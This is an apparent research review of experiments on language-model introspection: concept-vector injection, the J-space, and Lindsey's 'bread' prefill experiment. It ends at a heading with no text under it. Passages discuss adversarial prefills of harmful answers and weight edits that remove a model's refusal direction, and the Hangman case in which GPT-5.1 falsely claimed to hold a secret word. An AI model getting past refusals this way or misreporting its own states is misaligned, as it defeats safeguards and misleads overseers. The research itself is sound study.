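Training could bring out more of the ability. The researchers trained a fixed vector on correct answers about 400 concepts and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points without any false positives, while forced identification rose by only 22 points. Because this vector is the same with and without an injection, it cannot indicate which trials have one. Gemma must already have had that information, and the vector made Gemma more likely to report it.

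### Which states a model can put into words

Naming a concept requires a route from the model's internal state to a word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of Claude's internal states have such a route, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They began by measuring how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model is likely to say at that position or later:

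J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′. J is an average over 1,000 texts, so it captures general tendencies rather than the details of one prompt. Combining J with the matrix that turns the last layer into token scores gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Moving the residual stream along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

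"J-space" is the researchers' name for the states that consist of a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes representations outside the J-space as "less reportable". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a "reportable subframe". Both compare it to the shared workspace in a theory of the human brain, which holds that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters that workspace.

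The method selects directions by their effect on words, so concluding from this alone that they matter for reports would be circular. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used concept vectors made with Lindsey's procedure, which does not involve J. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only about 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder.

They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they used only the J-space parts to replace the chosen item with another, the new word entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they used only the remainders, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials, and even that effect vanished when they blocked the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

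A version of Lindsey's experiment gave a similar result. The researchers injected concepts during the user's turn and prefilled a claim that Claude had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, Claude's most likely guess was "elephant". With an injection, it named the right concept in most trials, and injecting the J-space part of a concept vector worked much better than injecting the rest of the vector. Because the claim of detection was prefilled, the experiment tests whether Claude can identify an injected concept and cannot show that Claude detected one.

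Attention mattered here, unlike in Gemma's detection circuit. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-space contents between positions reduced correct naming from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. One likely reason for this difference is that the injection covered only the user's turn, so the model had to retrieve the concept from earlier positions. In the Gemma experiments, the injection was still active when the model answered.

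The same information can also be available for one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude answered "French", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the passage. So naming the language depended on the J-space, but noticing the anomaly did not. This anomaly was in the text, so the result does not show that Claude detects injections the same way.

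The J-space also helps explain how a model might detect an injected concept without being able to name it. Most of a concept vector lies outside the J-space, where it might disturb the model enough to weaken the gates without making the right word likely. Testing this would require studying the J-space and the gates in the same model. Detection and naming may also have different origins, since Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a Claude model before post-training, whereas Gemma and OLMo could not yet detect injections at that stage.

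A concept can be in the J-space without appearing in what the model writes. In another test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two options, then prefilled the one it had rejected. Right after the prefilled choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, much more than when they prefilled the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the option it had rejected. The test measured how the model continued, not what it would have answered if asked whether it meant that choice.

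## Reporting a state that has already passed

In most of the experiments so far, the injection was still active while the model answered, so a correct report could describe the model's present state rather than an earlier one. A question like "Did you mean to say that?" is about a state that has already passed. To test whether a model can access such a state, an experimenter has to switch off the injection before the answer begins, so that its only remaining trace is in the cache.

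Lederman and Mahowald stopped some injections early in the experiment where Qwen3-235B kept detecting injections but named them less often. They found no significant difference in detection at four of the layers, and at most others Qwen detected continuing injections only slightly more often. At layer 80, it detected slightly more of the injections that stopped early (3.6% against 2.4%). Qwen therefore does not need a continuing injection to claim a detection.

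For injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often once the injection stopped. For layers 20 to 40, stopping made no significant difference, so the cache carried enough for Qwen to keep mentioning the concept. The drop at higher layers may partly reflect how few layers remain to carry the content to later tokens.

### Telling a thought from the text

An injection might also make a model misread its input. The vector for "bread" comes from a prompt that contains the word, so adding the vector while the model reads a sentence about a clock could have much the same effect as writing "bread" into the sentence. The model would then be reporting text it had hallucinated.

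Lindsey tested this by injecting a concept only over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In one conversation, the user asked which word the model had thought about while reading the sentence. In another, with the same sentence and injection, the user asked the model to repeat the sentence. Both prompts told the model to answer immediately.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the first answer by choosing the most closely related word from a list of ten, one of which was the injected concept. An unrelated answer would match the concept about 10% of the time. The repeated line had to match the original exactly, apart from capital letters. Lindsey ran 50 random pairings of sentence and concept, and counted a pairing as a success only if both the answer and the repeated line passed.

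All the Claude models did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 performed best at intermediate strengths and at the same layer as in the detection experiment, about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey noticed that the Opus models did substantially worse when the prompt left out "Answer immediately".

Success on both questions shows that the injection did not overwrite the sentence, because the model could still copy it word for word. It also shows that the named concept did not come from an ongoing disturbance. But an impulse to say the concept would be enough to answer the first question, so the test does not show that the model recognized the concept as a thought. Lindsey does not find the result particularly surprising, because attention heads in early layers may retrieve the words while heads in later layers may retrieve more abstract content. The model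 would then only have to use the right heads for each instruction, as it does in many ordinary tasks.

This is also easier than answering "Did you mean to say that?" because the model already has its instruction in context when it processes the sentence.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the word's concept vector. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had almost no influence on what the model wrote. Models can thus represent a concept while writing about something else. Lindsey did not ask the models to report the word afterwards, and a correct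 report would not have shown access to an earlier state, because the instruction names the word.

### Injection into an earlier exchange

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues leave more text between the injection and the answer. In their main experiment, the first message explains concept injection to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a fixed assistant reply follows. While the model builds its cache for these two messages, the researchers inject a concept into layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers. They then remove the vector, ask the model whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, and start its answer with "The answer is". They record the probability of "yes" as the next word rather than sampling answers.

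Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%, so someone reading ordinary samples would conclude that the model detected nothing. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how a model could access earlier states through its cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. These figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. On average, "no" was still the more probable answer, even with both the document and an injection.

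When the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, they found a much stronger signal inside the model. "Yes" began to gain probability around layer 48, came close to 100% on injection trials between layers 58 and 62, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. This resembles the late suppression that Lederman and Mahowald found in larger models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to deny such abilities, but they did not test this. The signal at layer 60 shows that the model's activations contained information about the earlier injection, but not that the model had settled on "yes" and then concealed it.

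A general loss of confidence could also raise the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, since that is still below 50%. Two results count against this explanation. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points on average, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1 points across the same prompts. Some other prompts also pushed the average well above 50% on injection trials. But injection shifted the answers to questions that confuse the model, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection, so the evidence against a bias is stronger for some prompts than for others.

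The researchers also tested a less artificial earlier state. A version of the model that had been fine-tuned to behave badly built the cache for the first exchange, and the normal model then answered the question. This setup shifted answers to ambiguous control questions by 11.9 points on average, but answers about injection by only 0.8 points, so the researchers do not count the result as detection.

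### Measuring identification in bits

To test whether the cache also carried the concept's identity, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list several times. The answer was a digit, so a tendency to say "love" could not by itself produce the correct answer. They read the digits' probabilities at layer 62, near the peak of the signal, and left out the option "no injection".

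They measured the result as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the model's answer:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely concepts takes three bits, and picking one of nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. A model would score 0 if its answers were unrelated to the injection and 3.17 if it were always right.

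With the explanation alone, the score was 0.61 bits, and adding the document on introspection raised it to 1.05. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. A score of 0.61 bits means that learning the model's answer reduces uncertainty, on average, from that of guessing among nine concepts to that of guessing among about six. The equivalent is about four concepts for 1.05 bits and about three for 1.66.

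The average hides large differences between concepts. These are the results for the prompt that scored 1.05 bits:

| Concept | Probability of naming it when injected | Average probability of naming it across all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
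| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model gave the right concept an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Much of that average comes from "programming" and "truth", which the model also favored when the researchers had injected something else. "Love" is better evidence of sensitivity to content, because the model was eight times as likely to name it when it had been injected. The model's answers gave no usable evidence that "bread" had been injected.

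In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, one of the researchers argued that neither a bias toward "yes" nor general uncertainty could plausibly explain how the model identifies the concept after steering has stopped. That seems right, but another explanation also requires no introspection. If the first exchange had been about programming, the model would probably also have picked "programming" from the list. The injection may leave a similar trace in the cache, which the model may use just as it uses the content of any earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald object on these grounds that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing that an injection caused them.

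In the latest version of *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They now claim only that the model can report interventions in a way that depends on the concept, and say that none of their results requires the model to monitor its own states. They also note that the model identified concepts best under a prompt where it detected interventions no better than chance.

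### Why false explanations also help

Vague or false explanations also worked, so the document on introspection probably did not help by teaching the model how to look back at its earlier states. An earlier abstract, in the listing for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, suggested that it did by crediting "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". The latest version drops that wording because of this result.

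Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. In one description, they falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favor a concept. In another, they said only that they had done something to make a concept more salient, and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient "right now". The background texts included a piece on balcony gardening and "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so 50% is chance.

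| Description of the intervention | Accuracy without a document | Best accuracy with a document |
|---|---|---|
| A concept injected into the activations (true) | 50% | 70% (on AI introspection) |
| Weights fine-tuned toward a concept (false) | about 52% | 84% (on AI introspection) |
| A concept made more salient, method not stated | 68% | 84% (lorem ipsum) |

The model did at least as well when the prompt misdescribed what had happened, so its "yes" is not evidence that it can tell an injection from fine-tuning. The meaningless filler cannot have taught it anything about its cache. The researchers suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denial, that the vague wording avoids triggering it, and that the document on introspection helps the model overcome it. They also suggest that a model may represent what is prominent now more naturally than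 what someone did to its activations.

The second suggestion points to a weakness in the vague question. An injection makes a concept more salient, so a model could truthfully answer "yes" because of the concept's lingering effect, without representing its earlier state as a past state. Accuracy may be higher partly because the vague question is easier.

The effect of prompts also varies between models. Qwen2.5-72B reached 96.6% with the false description and a poetic text about salience. The document on introspection lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then said "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. A "no" to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about its earlier state, and a "yes" means little without control trials that use the same wording.

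### Which sentence received the injection?

In the sentence tests that Hahami and colleagues used, the vector is also gone by the time the model answers. Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research agency CNRS, developed a version with five sentences and injected the same vector into each in turn, so a vector that always made the model answer "3" would be right only one time in five. When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" instead, the model picked the injected sentence no more often than chance, so the injection does not make the model choose that sentence regardless of the question.

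Godet concludes that even small models have access to their internal states, and suspects that the hard part of Lindsey's test is getting models to report them. A simpler explanation is that the model picks whichever sentence stands out. When one reader asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was the most abstract, it chose the injected sentence about as often as when it was asked about the injection. Another reader put typos into one sentence without injecting anything, and the model always named that sentence as the injected one. With typos in one sentence and an injection in another, it chose the sentence with typos in 93.8% of trials, and in 92.5% even when warned about decoys. Godet replied to the abstractness result that a model might well perceive an injected thought as "more abstract" or "standing out". The model would then still be sensitive to an internal change, but that impression alone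 would not let it distinguish the change from an unusual feature of the text.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found some signs of a more specific response. The three models it tested located an injection among ten candidate tokens more often than chance, even with shuffled labels. When the experimenters replaced a token with the concept word and injected nothing, the models rarely chose it. They also failed to locate injections of random vectors of the same length. The models must therefore be responding to more than the word's meaning or the size of the disturbance, although an ordinary word in a list may be less conspicuous than a sentence full of typos.

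Locating an injection may also require very little of a model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* compares OLMo's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find the injected sentence from the model's activations just before the model answers. With nine sentences to choose from, guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance. By the end of the base model's training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

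Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time. In a separate test on random networks, without any question about an injection, a probe still did better than chance 256 tokens after the list (21.5%, against 10.9% without an injection). Attention spreads a strong disturbance to later tokens whether or not the network has learned anything, so a trace in the cache is not evidence that a model can introspect. During training, OLMo learned to turn the trace into an answer. It learned this without post-training, which both Gemma and OLMo had needed to answer "yes" or "no" about an injection.

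### Training a model to report

Researchers can also test what models can report by training them to do it. In the first version of *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) injected a concept into DeepSeek-7B at just one token, the last one before the answer. They trained the model on 40 concepts and tested it on 20 others.

Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and gave false positives on 6.7% of controls. After training, at the best injection strength, it detected and correctly named 17 of the 20 new concepts, with no false positives on 60 controls. Its detection rate did not change with stronger injections, but at the highest strength it correctly named only 55% of the concepts.

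The last token of the prompt is also where the model computes the first word of its answer, so that word could respond to the injection directly. But "I detect an injected thought" and "I do not detect any injected thoughts" differ only from the second word, and by then the injection has stopped and its trace is in the cache. The answer therefore depends on a prior state, though one only one token old. In the later version of the study, which also tested other positions, Gemma 2 9B detected 88% of injections at the first token of the prompt and 84% at the last, with false positives of 5–6%, so the distance between injection and answer seems to matter little to a trained model.

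The later version covers seven models and 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of injections and naming 71.2% of the concepts, again without false positives. DeepSeek-7B detected 50.0% and named 38.9%. These tests used different injection strengths and prompts from those in the first version.

The trained ability was also narrow. Gemma detected 89% of vectors made with the same method as in training, but only 1% of vectors made with principal component analysis, a method related to the one that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used. Detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched the training vectors. When the researchers steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because the originals often produced garbled text at high strengths.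 Still, the results don't show that the models used their detection of an injection to correct for it, which is the kind of wider use that Singh and colleagues would count as evidence of a second-order representation. Rivera and Africa say that the first model may only have learned to translate directions in its activations into words.

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman asked whether such training improves anything else. They injected only over the prompt, at strength 1, to avoid steering the model while it wrote its answer. They asked about detection and naming separately, and some of their prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary words such as "east" and "west" so that a bias toward "yes" could not help.

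One version of Gemma 3 27B was trained only to detect injections, and another was trained to name the injected concepts as well. On 50 new concepts, both versions detected every injection without a false positive. The second version named the concept in 84.6% of injection trials, compared with 2.6% for the version trained only on detection and 0% for the original model.

Neither version became significantly better at Lindsey's task of thinking about a word on request while copying a sentence. They also seemed no better than the original at answering questions about an injected concept without naming it. When asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, the original model and the detection-trained version answered "living" for all six examples, including concrete and spears. The version trained to name concepts answered the same question with "Popes" when the concept was popes.

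Thompson and colleagues conclude that these abilities may have little to do with a model of the self. Their evidence is suggestive but thin, because they tried only six concepts for each question about properties. The answer "Popes" also looks like a habit the model learned from being trained to reply with the concept's name, so the training may have fixed the form of its answers and hidden what else it could report. Neither study tested whether training on injected concepts would help a model tell a prefilled word from one it had been about to say.

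## Disowning a word one was made to say

In the bread experiment, the user never mentions injections and only asks whether the model meant to say a word, a question that could come up in any conversation. Lindsey wanted to see whether models introspect without being explicitly asked to when doing so is useful. Recognizing inserted words is useful because it helps a model resist prefills.

Each trial has four steps:

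1. The user writes "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", tells the model to answer immediately, and adds a sentence.
2. The experimenter fills the assistant's turn with one randomly chosen word.
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
4. The model answers in at most 20 tokens.

The words come from the 50 for which Lindsey had already made concept vectors. The 50 sentences describe everyday things, such as a leaky faucet or a canoe on a lake, so almost any random pairing of word and sentence is a poor fit. A few pairings would fit well, such as "bread" with a sentence about fresh bread in the oven, but they would rarely appear in a sample of 50.

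On injection trials, the experimenters inject a concept vector over the tokens of the sentence and stop before the prefilled word. If the model judges the word by what it had been about to output, injecting a vector for that same word might lead it to accept the prefill.

### The model's answers

After the "bread" vector led Claude Opus 4.1 to claim the prefilled word as its own, the model began to explain why bread had come to mind, then recognized that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. In a second example, the injection again led the model to claim a word it had otherwise denied intending, but this time it confidently gave a plausible reason.

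Lindsey chose both examples as successes, so they illustrate the effect without showing how common it is. To measure that, the experiment covers 50 random pairs of sentence and word and uses an apology rate:

apology rate = answers that disown the word ÷ all answers

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer claimed that the model had intended to say the prefilled word. It saw the word and the answer but not the sentence, so how well the word fitted could not influence its verdict. Apologies and statements that the word was an accident both counted as "no".

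The judge had no separate category for evasive or garbled answers. A garbled answer contains no claim of intention, so a judge following the instructions would probably count it as an apology. Strong injections often garble a model's output, so this scoring is more likely to hide an effect at high strengths than to create one.

Lindsey explains in a footnote that an answer does not count as an apology if it claims the word and then backs away from the claim, like the one about bread. The 20-token limit can also keep such a reversal from being counted, by cutting off the answer before it appears. Lindsey considers the limit sufficient because the first few tokens usually show which kind of answer it is. The apology rate therefore measures the model's initial response, and a lower rate may reflect many claims that the model would have dropped a sentence later.

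Someone else wrote the word, so it is not quite true for the model to say either that it meant the word or that it said it by accident. Apologizing for a slip even accepts having said the word. A model can therefore disown a word without having any idea where it came from.

The question also hints that something went wrong, and there are no trials in which the model is asked whether it meant a word it chose itself. A high apology rate could therefore come from a model that apologizes whenever it is asked about accidents. The rate becomes informative when it changes while the text stays the same.

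### What the controls exclude

Lindsey compared four conditions, giving the rates as graphs:

| Vector injected | Tokens that receive it | Opus 4.1's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Usually disowns the word |
| The prefilled word | The sentence | Disowns it less often, for injections in a certain range of layers |
| A random other word | The sentence | No comparable drop |
| The prefilled word | The question after the prefill | No comparable drop |

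Injecting a vector for a random other word tests whether any injection would have the same effect. If injections simply made the model less sure of itself, or more inclined to say yes, a vector for "volcanoes" should make it accept "bread" about as readily as a vector for "bread" does. In this experiment the vector has to match the word, which is an advantage over the detection task, where "yes" is the right answer whichever concept is injected. It is less clear how close the match must be, because the experiment compares the same word with a random one, and a vector for "rice" might also lead the model to say it had meant "bread".

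Injecting "bread" into the question tests whether the model accepts the word just because the concept is active when it answers. If so, this injection should work at least as well as one in the earlier sentence, since it is closer to the answer. It worked less well, so the concept apparently has to be present before the word appears.

That comparison has a weakness, since the sentence and the question differ in more than position. The model has to understand the question to answer it, and an injection there might interfere with that. Injecting the vector into a neutral remark between the prefilled word and the question would be a cleaner test of timing.

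If the injection made the model misread the sentence as mentioning bread, the model would have good reason to accept the word as its own. Lindsey therefore measured how often the model could still copy the sentence, as in the experiment on thoughts and text.

Accurate copying shows that the words are intact, but their meaning may still have changed, because an injection at a middle layer alters the cache only in the higher layers. The four conditions therefore cannot show whether the model finds a trace of an earlier plan to say "bread" or makes a new judgment that the word suits the sentence.

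### An earlier layer than in the other tasks

In Opus 4.1, injections lowered the apology rate most at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Injections two thirds of the way up were not effective here, although that layer had been best both for detecting injected thoughts and for telling thoughts from text.

The difference from the task on thoughts and text is surprising because both experiments begin with the same prompt and inject the vector into the same tokens. In that task, the model chooses the word itself. When someone else had written the same kind of word into the reply, the model kept disowning it, even with the injection at the layer where it named concepts best. An injection that readily makes a model say "bread" is apparently not enough to make it accept "bread" as something it meant to say.

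Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether their output was consistent with it. On this view, introspection in language models is a collection of narrow abilities, each used in its own context. If a model can name an injected concept, that would then be poor evidence that it can tell whether it meant what it said.

The number of steps in each task might also explain the difference. The model has to carry the concept from the sentence to the reply to name it, but accepting a prefilled word requires carrying the concept into a later turn, comparing it with the word and answering based on the result. The concept may also have to pass through the position just before the reply, where the model predicts the reply's first word. As in the sentence tests, a concept that enters at too high a layer may arrive too late to affect the answer. The best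 layer could therefore differ between the tasks even if they used much of the same mechanism.

### Differences between Claude models

To compare models, Lindsey calculated how far the matching injection lowered the apology rate and took the largest drop at any layer and strength:

drop = min(A₀, A₁) − A₂

Here A₀ is the apology rate without an injection, A₁ the rate with a random other concept injected, and A₂ the rate with the matching concept injected. Suppose a model disowns 90% of the words without an injection, 80% with a random concept and 50% with the matching one. The drop is then 30 percentage points, measured from 80% rather than 90%, because injecting any concept could disturb the model enough to cause the other 10.

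Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest drops. Many of the other models showed the effect to a lesser degree, but taking the best result from many settings exaggerates it. If the injections had no effect and a model's true apology rate were 90% in all three conditions, chance alone could still produce a drop of around ten points in the best of several dozen settings, with 50 trials per condition. Small drops are therefore weak evidence. The result for Opus 4.1 is harder to dismiss as luck because it appeared across a range of layers.

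The models may also start from different apology rates, which limits how far each rate can fall. A model that disowns only 40% of prefilled words without an injection cannot drop by more than 40 points, however much its answers depend on its earlier activations. Some of the variation between models may therefore reflect how readily each one apologizes, which depends partly on post-training. Lindsey warns more generally that the Claude models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why their results vary.

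### Claiming a word and explaining it

In both examples, Opus 4.1 claimed the word as its own and invented a reason for it. The claim changed when the activations changed, so it depended on the model's internal state, though it was wrong about who had chosen the word. The invented reason did not describe that state. Bread was prominent because researchers had injected the concept, but the model gave a story about how the word had come to mind.

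The model's false explanation of why it said the word resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, except that here the experimenter knows the real cause and can tell that the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation doesn't show that the model was guessing when it claimed to have meant the word, because a model may be sensitive to an earlier state without having access to what produced it. But its answer about why it said a word deserves less trust than its answer about whether it meant to.

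The model's retreat in the bread example rests on yet another kind of evidence, the transcript itself. By that point the transcript included the model's explanation, and any reader could see that the explanation was strained. The retreat therefore fails the criterion of internality and is not evidence that the model had access to an internal state.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion of Lindsey's paper suggested a more mundane explanation. The injection may have made the model less certain that the sentence had nothing to do with bread, until it tried to work out the connection. This fits the bread example well. In the other example, the model came up with a plausible connection, so it had no reason to disown the word. How firmly a model stands by a word may then depend more on how easily it can invent a link to the sentence than on how likely it had been to say the word.

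One could test this by choosing words in advance that are easy or hard to connect with the sentence and giving the model room for a full answer. The apology rates cannot test it, because words and sentences were paired at random and 20 tokens leave little room for an explanation. The rates also do not measure how often the model invents an explanation.

### Attempts on open models

No one appears to have published a replication of the full experiment, with both the prefill and the injection, on an open model. Singh and colleagues retested only one of Lindsey's experiments, the detection task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mentions the prefill experiment, but the replications it describes concern injected thoughts.

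Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the most similar timing, but they asked whether the model had detected an injection. A model that can't answer that question may still respond differently when asked whether it meant a word. Lederman and Mahowald wrote the concept's name into the assistant's turn, as in the bread experiment, but they too asked only about injected thoughts.

Other researchers have used Lindsey's question without the injection. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put it word for word to ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They prefilled the beginning of an answer to a harmful request, let the model continue it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. They also asked about answers written without a prefill, which provides the comparison missing from the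 bread experiment:

recognition gap = share of ordinary answers claimed − share of prefilled answers claimed

The gap is the percentage of ordinary answers a model claimed as intended minus the percentage of prefilled answers it claimed, so a model that disowned every answer would have a gap of zero. When the prefill changed whether the model refused the request, the ten models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed 12.7% of the prefilled answers and about 87% of the ordinary ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

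So Claude is not the only model that disowns prefilled text, but these results provide little evidence about whether a model can access an earlier state. A model may disown a harmful answer because of its content, which any reader of the transcript can judge. With a random word like "bread", the only such reason to reject it is its poor fit with the sentence.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters denied it almost every time, with or without a prefill. The same models had distinguished prefilled answers from their own when asked what they had meant. The bread experiment used only one wording, so Claude's answers might be just as sensitive to how the question is phrased.

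Anyone repeating the bread experiment would first need an open model that reliably disowns odd but harmless words. If the model already accepted "bread" without an injection, the injection would have few apologies to remove.

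## Consulting an earlier intention or working the answer out again

Claude Opus 4.1 disowns a prefilled word such as "bread" less often when a matching vector has altered how it reads the sentence before it. Lindsey infers that the model refers back to its activations from before the reply to decide whether the word was its own. The inference takes six steps:

1. The transcript is the same with and without the injection.
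2. The model's verdict on the word changes.
3. So the verdict depends on something other than the transcript.
4. The change requires a vector for the same word, injected before that word.
5. So the model compares the word with an earlier state.
6. That state is an intention, in the sense of a stored prediction of what the model was about to say.

Steps 1 and 2 are secure for Opus 4.1 if "changes" means a lower apology rate, not a reversal on every trial. Step 3 follows, but with a limit. In an ordinary conversation, the transcript determines the whole cache, so the verdict ultimately depends only on the transcript. The experiment shows that altering the activations on the sentence can sway the verdict. Concluding that these activations also sway it in ordinary use requires assuming that the injection exaggerates a normal process. That assumption is reasonable because a vector can act only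 through connections the model already has, but a strong vector may act through connections that usually contribute little.

"Before" in step 4 could refer to position in the transcript or to order of processing, since the sentence precedes the prefilled word in both. Moving the injection to the question changed both. The vector may have to be present when the model processes "bread", or it may only have to be on the sentence when the model attends to it from the question.

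### Expectations and choices

A model could plausibly make the comparison in step 5 even with no view of itself. In the essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, Shiller points out that people online sometimes type nonsense and then explain it, for example by blaming a cat on the keyboard. To predict such text well, a model has to detect the break and predict an excuse. Retrieving its earlier predictions would also take less computation than rebuilding them at every token. Shiller therefore finds it hard to deny that the model revisits its earlier processing, but calls this "efficient reutilization" rather than introspection. On this view, the "bread" vector may encode only that bread would fit naturally into what comes next.

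Step 6 needs more than an expectation, because an intention to say "bread" would single out that word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the program always picks the most probable token until the final answer, which it picks at random. The model's state is then identical in every run until the answer begins, yet the answers can differ, so the earlier state cannot have settled which number the model would name. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

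*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a similar case. GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a secret five-letter word and told the user that the word had no "A". When the user paused the game and asked it to be honest, the model answered that it had no stored word and had been role-playing. This answer is also just a later report, so it is no better evidence than the original statement.

This objection only partly applies to Lindsey's experiment, because the experiment changes the earlier state directly and doesn't rely on the model's later account of it. Shkolnikov's point still limits what a model could recall. The state just before the reply favors some words without settling on one, so a model looking back could find at most that "bread" had been likely. Whether a strong tendency counts as an intention is a separate, philosophical question.

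### One injection that changes two things

Even if the model compares "bread" with something earlier, the experiment doesn't show what that earlier thing is. The vector goes into the tokens of the sentence. These tokens shape the prediction the model forms just before the reply, and the model would also use them to work out the answer again.

In an example with invented probabilities, a model reads a sentence about a clock ticking on a wall and accepts a prefilled word if it gives that word a probability above 5%. Without an injection, the model gives "bread" a probability of 0.01% just before the reply. It would reach the same figure if it reconsidered the sentence later, so it disowns the word either way. Injecting "bread" into the sentence raises the stored prediction for the word to 30%. When the question arrives, the sentence's entries in the cache still carry the injected vector, so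 a fresh estimate is also high, at 25%. The model therefore accepts the word whether it consults its stored prediction or ignores it and makes a fresh estimate.

Lindsey's controls don't separate the two accounts. Injecting a vector for "volcanoes" would raise the probability of "volcanoes" in both the stored prediction and the fresh one, and leave the probability of "bread" near zero in both. A vector injected during the question would change neither the stored prediction nor the sentence.

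The experiment rules out one end of Lindsey's spectrum, where the model goes back only to the words. If it did that, an injection that leaves the words intact would make no difference. At the other end, the model consults a finished representation of what it was about to say. An injection could alter many things between these two ends, such as the topic of the sentence, the associations it calls up or a rough set of suitable replies.

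The layer results weakly suggest that the verdict does not depend on the finished prediction. The layer at which injections best made Opus 4.1 name a concept was not effective in the prefill experiment. Injections there presumably raised the concept's stored probability the most, so they should have worked well if the verdict depended on the finished prediction, unless that prediction forms too high in the network for the comparison to use it.

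Harmful prefills raise the same difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six open models to remove the direction in their activations that produces refusals. The models then claimed prefilled and ordinary answers as their own at almost the same rate. Before the edit, models that disowned a prefilled answer mostly cited safety or their rules for refusing, which suggests that they judged the answer afresh and found that they would refuse the request. But a model about to refuse also stores a prediction of that refusal just before its reply, and the edit removes this too. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap between the two rates in most cases, so the refusal direction is probably not the only factor.

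### Concordance heads

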